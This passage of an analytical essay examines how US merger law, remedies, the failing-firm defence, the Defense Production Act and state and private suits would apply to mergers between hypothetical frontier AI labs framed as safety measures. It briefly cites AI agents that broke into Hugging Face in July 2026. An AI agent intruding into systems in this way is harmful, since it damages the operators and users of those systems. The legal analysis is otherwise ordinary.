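*The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder 2026, draft) traces the 2023 revision partly to the belief that the big platforms had secured their positions by acquiring hundreds of smaller firms. It reports a "null result" for high-tech merger enforcement. That fits the record on these six deals, since the Agencies had the new theories available for all of them.

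### When the buyer also takes a stake

Meta's deal with Scale AI was different because Meta bought 49% of the company. Reports at the time described the stake as non-voting. If so, Meta might not have had to file, because the filing rules apply to voting shares.

Section 7 covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, so the government wouldn't have to argue that employees are assets. Under Guideline 11 the Agencies consider three ways a minority stake can harm competition. As Proskauer summarises them, the investor may be able to influence the other company, for example by choosing its directors or managers, may have less reason to compete with that company, and may see its confidential information.

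Influence was an obvious concern at Scale AI, even though Meta's stake carried no voting rights, because Scale's founder went to run Meta's new AI laboratory and reportedly stayed on Scale's board. But the most visible harm involved the third concern, because Scale prepared training data for Meta's rivals, and that work can reveal what a rival is trying to build. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties because they saw Scale as part of a competitor. By leaving, they protected their secrets but lost a supplier that had been independent.

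The invented labs illustrate the effect on the incentive to compete. If Lab A raises its price and loses $100 of sales, about $12 of that goes to Lab D, and half of the $12 is profit. With a 49% stake in Lab D, Lab A would recover about $3 of its loss. With a 49% stake in Lab B, it would recover about $11, almost half of what it would recover by merging with Lab B. A passive investment in a close rival can therefore weaken the incentive to compete more than buying all of a distant one.

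In Deal 4, a stake in Lab E would give Lab A a share of any profit Lab E made later. It would also make the government's case easier, so Lab A has a good reason not to ask for one.

### Does a safety motive change anything?

Section 7 concerns effects, so a good motive doesn't exempt a deal. The Idaho hospital lost even though the judge believed it wanted to help patients. Motive can still help a court predict what a buyer will do, and in Deal 4 the safety motive mostly helps the government's case.

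If Lab A said that hiring Lab E's team would let it slow down, it would be admitting, as in Deal 3, that the deal removes a competitive threat. That would make it harder to argue that a licence and some job offers differ in substance from a merger.

The non-exclusive licence could also cancel the deal's safety benefit. In the race model, Lab E's capability of 0.95 held Lab A's safety down to 0.1, and buying Lab E raised Lab A's safety to 0.2. In Deal 4, Lab E can still license its models to Lab C. If that raised Lab C's capability from 0.7 to 0.95, Lab A's safety would stay at 0.1 despite the deal. Lab A could prevent this by insisting on an exclusive licence, but then it would probably have to file and go through the review that the non-exclusive licence avoids.

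Even if Lab A wants to keep Lab E's models off the market because they are dangerous, its documents would describe a plan to pay $8 billion for a competitor's technology and not release it, which is very close to the "buy and kill" that Meador described. Lab A would need evidence about the models themselves, such as failed safety tests that Lab E ran before the negotiations began.

If Lab A wanted only Lab E's 30 safety researchers and a licence to its testing tools, the competition case against the deal would be far weaker. Lab E would keep the people who train its models and the money to sell them, and on the estimates above customers would lose 24 points of expected benefit. The Agencies might still look at the market for safety researchers, which could be very narrow. If Lab A employed 40% of them and Lab E 10%, the deal would raise that market's HHI by 800 points. Lab A could more credibly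 claim a real benefit if it used the tools to make its own products more reliable. It would still have to explain why it needed the people as well as the tools, since Lab E could license the tools to every lab without anybody changing jobs.

Safety researchers do move between labs without any deal. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI received no licence fee, and nobody could sensibly have called his move a merger. A review that slowed such moves would weaken one of the few pressures towards safety that rivalry creates.

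Moving a whole safety team by agreement could make the world less safe, even if every member does better work at Lab A. Lab E would still have its models, computing power and commercial incentives, but it would have lost the people most likely to object to a release. If it didn't replace them, it might release models sooner. The Agencies would have little reason to stop the deal, because Lab E would remain a competitor.

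## Choose a remedy or another legal route

If a reviewer finds that one of the four deals threatens competition, the agency can sue to block it, accept the sale of part of the business, accept promises about how the merged firm will behave, or take no action. The Guidelines don't cover remedies, so reviewers rely on past settlements, court decisions and public statements by the Agencies' leaders.

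An agency's decision not to challenge a merger doesn't make it lawful. The agency can still sue years later, although the FTC's loss to Meta illustrates how hard such cases are to win.

### Selling part of the business

The Agencies' preferred remedy is divestiture, in which the merging firms sell a business to a buyer who will compete with them. In June 2026, for example, the FTC said it would let the hospital group Ascension buy AmSurg if Ascension sold surgery centres in five areas where the two overlapped, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* for the second quarter of 2026.

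Labs don't compete in separate local markets, so it is harder to find a part of the business to sell. In Deal 1, Lab A could keep 5 points of Lab B's 30% share without raising the HHI by more than 100 points, if a new independent company took the other 25. But that company would need most of Lab B's researchers, models and computing power to hold its share. It would then compete with Lab A about as closely as Lab B did, and the race would continue.

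The labs might instead offer to sell Lab B's customer contracts to one of the small labs, with a licence to Lab B's current models, while keeping the researchers. The HHI would rise by only 60 points, but a year later the models would be out of date and the small lab would have no team able to replace them. Ferguson (2026), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, lists what the Kroger judge considered when the supermarkets offered to sell 579 stores, including the buyer's experience, the scope of the sale and the buyer's independence from the seller. The judge blocked the merger despite the offer.

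A divestiture could work for Deal 2. If Labs C and D competed mainly over coding agents, Lab D could sell its agent, and transfer the team behind it, to a developer with its own models.

### The return of promises about conduct

Conduct remedies, also called behavioural remedies, are promises about what the merged firm will do. Antitrust officials have long disliked them. Makan Delrahim, who ran the Antitrust Division in President Trump's first term, said that "antitrust is law enforcement, it's not regulation". In May 2025 Ferguson urged "substantial caution" because they are hard to enforce and can leave the FTC monitoring individual companies.

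The Agencies became somewhat more open to them in 2026. On 1 May the FTC let 365 Retail Markets, which supplies kiosks for unstaffed shops in offices, buy the payment-software company Cantaloupe on condition that Cantaloupe's competing kiosk business was sold. The merged company also had to connect its software and hardware with those of other firms on fair terms for ten years, with a monitor overseeing compliance. Commissioner Mark Meador said the company could otherwise have undermined the sale of the kiosk business by denying its new owner the software it needed at a reasonable price.

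In a September speech quoted by Legal 500, Ferguson went further and called well-designed conduct remedies "sometimes the best approach to vertical-merger problems". Vertical mergers combine a supplier with its customer. He also warned that a promise may expire while the threat to competition remains.

By late 2026, a conduct promise had a reasonable chance of being accepted if it supported a divestiture or settled a problem between a supplier and its customers. Deal 1 fits neither case, because it combines direct competitors and the labs would be offering promises in place of a divestiture. A cloud company that bought Lab B would have a better chance with a promise to keep renting chips to other labs.

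If the agency rejected their promises, Labs A and B could also present them to a judge, which lawyers call "litigating the fix". Ferguson complains that the government then has to predict the effect of the remedy as well as the merger. Courts have differed on such promises. When the chief executive of Penguin Random House promised that its imprints would keep bidding against those of a publisher it wanted to buy, a judge in 2022 called this an "unenforceable promise". In 2025 a Texas judge allowed the mattress maker Tempur Sealy to buy the retailer Mattress Firm after it committed to sell some stores and to reserve showroom space for rivals for five years.

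### Four conditions for a safety merger

Under Guideline 5, the Agencies are unlikely to credit promises to protect rivals when those promises don't align with the merged firm's incentives. The same doubt makes sense for safety promises. A promise matters most when the firm would prefer to break it, so an outsider has to be able to detect a breach and penalize it heavily.

| Condition | Who would monitor it | How a breach would show | What happens when it expires |
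| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of computing power goes to safety work | An engineer with access to the lab's usage records | The records show how many chips the lab used, but the purpose is open to argument | The lab can move the chips to other work at once |
| Outside evaluators test every model before release | The evaluators, if the lab can't choose or dismiss them | A release without a report, or a complaint about access | The lab can send them away when its models are most capable |
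| Rivals can license the merged lab's models on equal terms | The rivals, with a monitor to settle disputes | Late delivery, higher prices or a weaker version | Rivals that stopped training their own models have no substitute |
| No release without eight weeks of tests | Anyone can check the release date, but only insiders can check the tests | An early release is public, but use inside the lab is not | The lab can return to three weeks |

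OpenAI has already tried something like the first condition. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team researching how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, when OpenAI was breaking up the team, the press reported that the team had received far less. The promise gave no outsider a right to inspect the records.

Even with inspections, the merged lab could argue about what counts as safety work. Suppose it has a million chips and must reserve 200,000 for safety. If it counts 120,000 that it already uses to train models to follow instructions, which customers pay for anyway, the remedy adds only 80,000. Full compliance might not achieve much either, since the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is still above 50% with a 25% safety share.

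Outside evaluators would probably do more good, if they were independent. Paramount agreed to create a board to protect the editorial independence of CBS and CNN, but the merged company's own directors will appoint its members (del Barco, 2026, *Paramount settles lawsuit with 12 states over Warner Bros. Discovery merger*). An agency should insist on approving the evaluators itself. But evaluators wouldn't restore competition. Customers would still have lost the choice between Labs A and B, and an antitrust agency has no authority to accept that loss in exchange for better testing. Labs can also invite evaluators in without merging, as Anthropic has promised to do.

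Licensed access does address competition, and the FTC has accepted a similar remedy. In 2018 it let Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK, the largest supplier of the solid rocket motors used in missiles, on condition that Northrop sell motors to competing missile makers on equal terms. Northrop has since asked the FTC to end the order, arguing that it is no longer needed to protect competition, and the FTC sought public comments in April 2026.

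Licensing would work against the purpose of a safety merger, though, as it would in Deal 4. If licensing raised Lab C's capability to 0.95 in the race model, the merged lab's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, below the 0.2 without a merger. The merged lab could instead sell access to its models and keep the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Lab C would then learn much less, but it would be reselling its main competitor's product.

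A limit on releases would secure the benefit the labs are claiming, but it would require a competition agency to order a firm with 65% of sales to serve its customers later. The states that settled with Paramount instead wanted a minimum number of releases. NPR's *Paramount makes concessions to salvage $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery deal* (2026) explains that Paramount must release 30 films in each of the first two years and 32 in each of the next three or face a financial penalty, and that a trustee will check. A reviewer who followed that example would require a minimum number of new AI models a year, which would keep the labs racing.

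All four conditions need a penalty large enough to deter violations. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC order is about $53,000 a day for each violation, or $1.6 million for a month. If releasing a model a month early earned the merged lab $100 million, it would willingly pay the penalty. Paramount's settlement includes a stronger threat, because the company may have to sell assets if it misses the film quotas. That threat would be weaker against labs that had already combined their teams and models. The agency could require the merged firm to run Lab B separately to keep a later sale possible. Common ownership might still slow releases, but the labs would give up the benefits of sharing safety staff and test results.

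The conditions could also expire too early. Paramount's film commitments last five years. In Gan's main case, the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 69 months at the coordinated pace, so a five-year condition that started with it would end nine months before the transition was complete. The FTC, with about 1,100 employees and a budget below $400 million, would supervise a company with $13 billion in sales. The rocket venture, by contrast, had a compliance officer appointed by its main customer, the Pentagon.

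### A lab that runs out of money

The failing-firm defence could let a deal through without any remedy. The Justice Department's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* lists three requirements from the Supreme Court, and the parties must meet all of them:

- **Probable failure:** the firm faces a "grave probability" of business failure. The Agencies usually look for evidence that it can't pay its debts in the near future. Losses or falling sales alone aren't enough.
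- **No prospect of reorganisation:** the firm has little or no chance of recovering through bankruptcy. Evidence that it tried to settle its debts with creditors is important.
- **No other buyer:** the firm made good-faith efforts to find offers less dangerous to competition, and failed.

Suppose Lab D has $300 million left and a $900 million chip payment due in March. Lab A offers to buy it for $3 billion, and the merger would raise the HHI by 560 points. The payment Lab D can't cover is strong evidence on the first requirement. Its losses would add little, because most AI startups lose money. The second requirement is harder to judge. A bankruptcy court could let Lab D cancel expensive chip contracts, but its researchers might leave before it recovered. Lab D would need to document its talks with creditors and any resignations.

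The third requirement would probably decide the case. The Agencies treat any offer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative, and they define liquidation value as the most the assets could fetch outside the market. Model weights have little use outside the AI market, so this value might be only $400 million, mostly for equipment. If a cloud company with no models of its own offered $1.2 billion, Lab D could not reject that offer and still claim to be a failing firm, even though its shareholders would get $1.8 billion less than Lab A was offering.

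The FTC confirmed this position in the Fairfield hospital case. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Meador, Ferguson (2026) wrote that a seller that receives an offer preserving competition may not accept an anticompetitive one, even if it pays more. FTC staff check whether the seller approached all potential buyers, gave them enough time and equal information, dealt with them in good faith, and properly considered offers that raised no competition concerns. If the search was inadequate, the FTC may ask the seller to repeat it. Ferguson also cites a 2017 case in which a judge rejected the defence because the seller had dealt with essentially one bidder and then signed terms that shut out the rest. Lab D should therefore refuse if Lab A demands exclusive talks at the start.

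The failing-firm defence can succeed. Mondaq's *Lessons From a Failing Firm* reports that when Scott & White wanted to buy King's Daughters, the only other independent hospital provider in its Texas county, the FTC required that another hospital system get a chance to buy King's Daughters. That system declined, and the FTC closed its investigation.

Fairfield began looking for a buyer in autumn 2024 and announced the final one in September 2026. Few labs could keep their staff through two years of uncertainty, so Lab D would have to start its search while it still had money, before it could honestly say it was about to fail.

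### Could fear of an unsafe buyer replace the search?

Lab D might say that a wide search for a buyer is dangerous. Anyone who gets a copy of its weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A bankruptcy sale would increase the risk, because creditors want the highest price and may not care who pays it. Lab D would therefore prefer to sell quietly to Lab A, which has good security and experienced safety staff.

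The Agencies' conditions don't allow for this. They compare buyers by the danger each poses to competition, and they treat an offer above liquidation value as reasonable regardless of the bidder's security. A good reason to keep these conditions is that the leading labs usually have the largest safety teams, so Lab A could otherwise call itself the safest buyer for almost any struggling competitor.

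The danger is real and justifies controlling what bidders see, but Lab D can do that and still search for a buyer. Bidders can examine accounts, contracts and test results, and try the model on Lab D's own computers, without receiving the weights. Outside evaluators could inspect the security of the two or three serious bidders. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review a foreign bid for national security risks. Lab D could even destroy the weights of its most dangerous model and sell the rest of the business.

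The hardest case would be if only two bidders remained and the evaluators found that the one competing with Lab A could not protect the weights. Lab D would still fail the written test. Officials could decide not to sue, and a letter from a national security agency would help them justify that. They could reasonably ask first whether the other bidder could fix its security within a few months.

### Asking Congress

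Congress can exempt a merger from the antitrust laws and has done so. In 1966 it allowed the American Football League and the National Football League to combine, provided that the agreement increased the number of professional clubs. In 1969 the Supreme Court applied the failing-firm test strictly against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had merged their business operations. Congress responded the next year with the Newspaper Preservation Act. With the attorney general's approval, the act lets newspapers share printing and advertising sales if one is in probable danger of failing and their newsrooms stay independent.

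The newspaper law is a possible model for labs because it lets competitors combine only some functions. A similar law could let two labs merge their safety testing while requiring them to keep selling separate products, but it would not stop them from racing each other to develop AI.

The Schiff–Banks bill would give Deal 1 little protection, so Congress would have to exempt mergers expressly, which would mean voting to give one company 65% of the market.

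### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to organise industry for national defence, already provides the other route. Section 708 allows companies to make "voluntary agreements" with the government's approval. The president or a delegate must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that the companies can't reasonably achieve the purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. Federal officials supervise the meetings and keep a transcript. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

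Companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust claims, unless they acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

Labs A, B and C might use it to agree on limits to training or a minimum testing period. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so they could point to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The president would have to accept that slowing American labs helps defend the country, but an administration worried about China might believe the opposite.

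Section 708 is very unlikely to protect a merger. The labs could try to raise its defence against a Section 7 suit, because the defence isn't limited to Sherman Act claims. But it covers only what companies do to develop or carry out a supervised, temporary agreement, while a merger is permanent and also combines pricing, sales and hiring. The attorney general would also have trouble finding that nothing less anticompetitive would work, because a pacing agreement between separate labs would be less anticompetitive. If the president approved a pacing agreement, it could include Lab C, which Deal 1 leaves out, and Labs A and B would have less reason to merge.

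### Who can still sue

If the Agencies let Deal 1 through, state attorneys general can sue under Section 7 to protect their residents. In *American Stores* (1990), California sued over a supermarket merger the day after the FTC gave final approval to a settlement allowing it, and the Supreme Court held that a court could order the company to sell stores in such a case.

The DOJ approved the Paramount deal without asking for changes. The twelve states then sued on 13 July 2026, alleging that the merged company would have about 27% of wide-release film distribution (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger*, 2026). A judge temporarily stopped the deal that week, and the companies then agreed to wait for a ruling or until June 2027. In Deal 1, the states could cite a 65% share and start with a presumption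 of illegality.

States are also limited in their ability to fight mergers. Paramount threatened to leave California if the state's attorney general didn't negotiate. Four states held out against the settlement but decided that continuing without California wasn't worth the expense, according to The Korea Times' *Paramount settles with US states to clear Warner Bros. mega-merger* (2026). Many AI labs are based in California and could make the same threat. The National Law Review reports that some states now hire private law firms to share the work, and that in October the DOJ announced it was referring some mergers with mainly local effects to the states. The DOJ would presumably handle a merger of frontier labs itself, but states don't need its permission to sue.

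Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction too, and customers who overpay after an unlawful merger can claim three times their losses. If Deal 1 raised prices by 10% on $13 billion of sales, the claims could reach $3.9 billion a year. Workers can also sue. The Writers Guild of America challenged the Paramount deal the day after the states did, arguing that a larger buyer of scripts would pay writers less. The Guild settled in September, partly because it couldn't afford to continue without the states. Large companies that buy access to AI models could afford a much longer case.

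Lab C would find it harder to sue. In *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a competitor must show the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent, and losing sales to a more efficient rival doesn't qualify. Lab C would benefit if the merged lab raised its prices or released models later, so it would need a different complaint, such as losing access to chips. Someone who bought nothing from the labs and only feared that the merged company would be more dangerous would have no antitrust claim.
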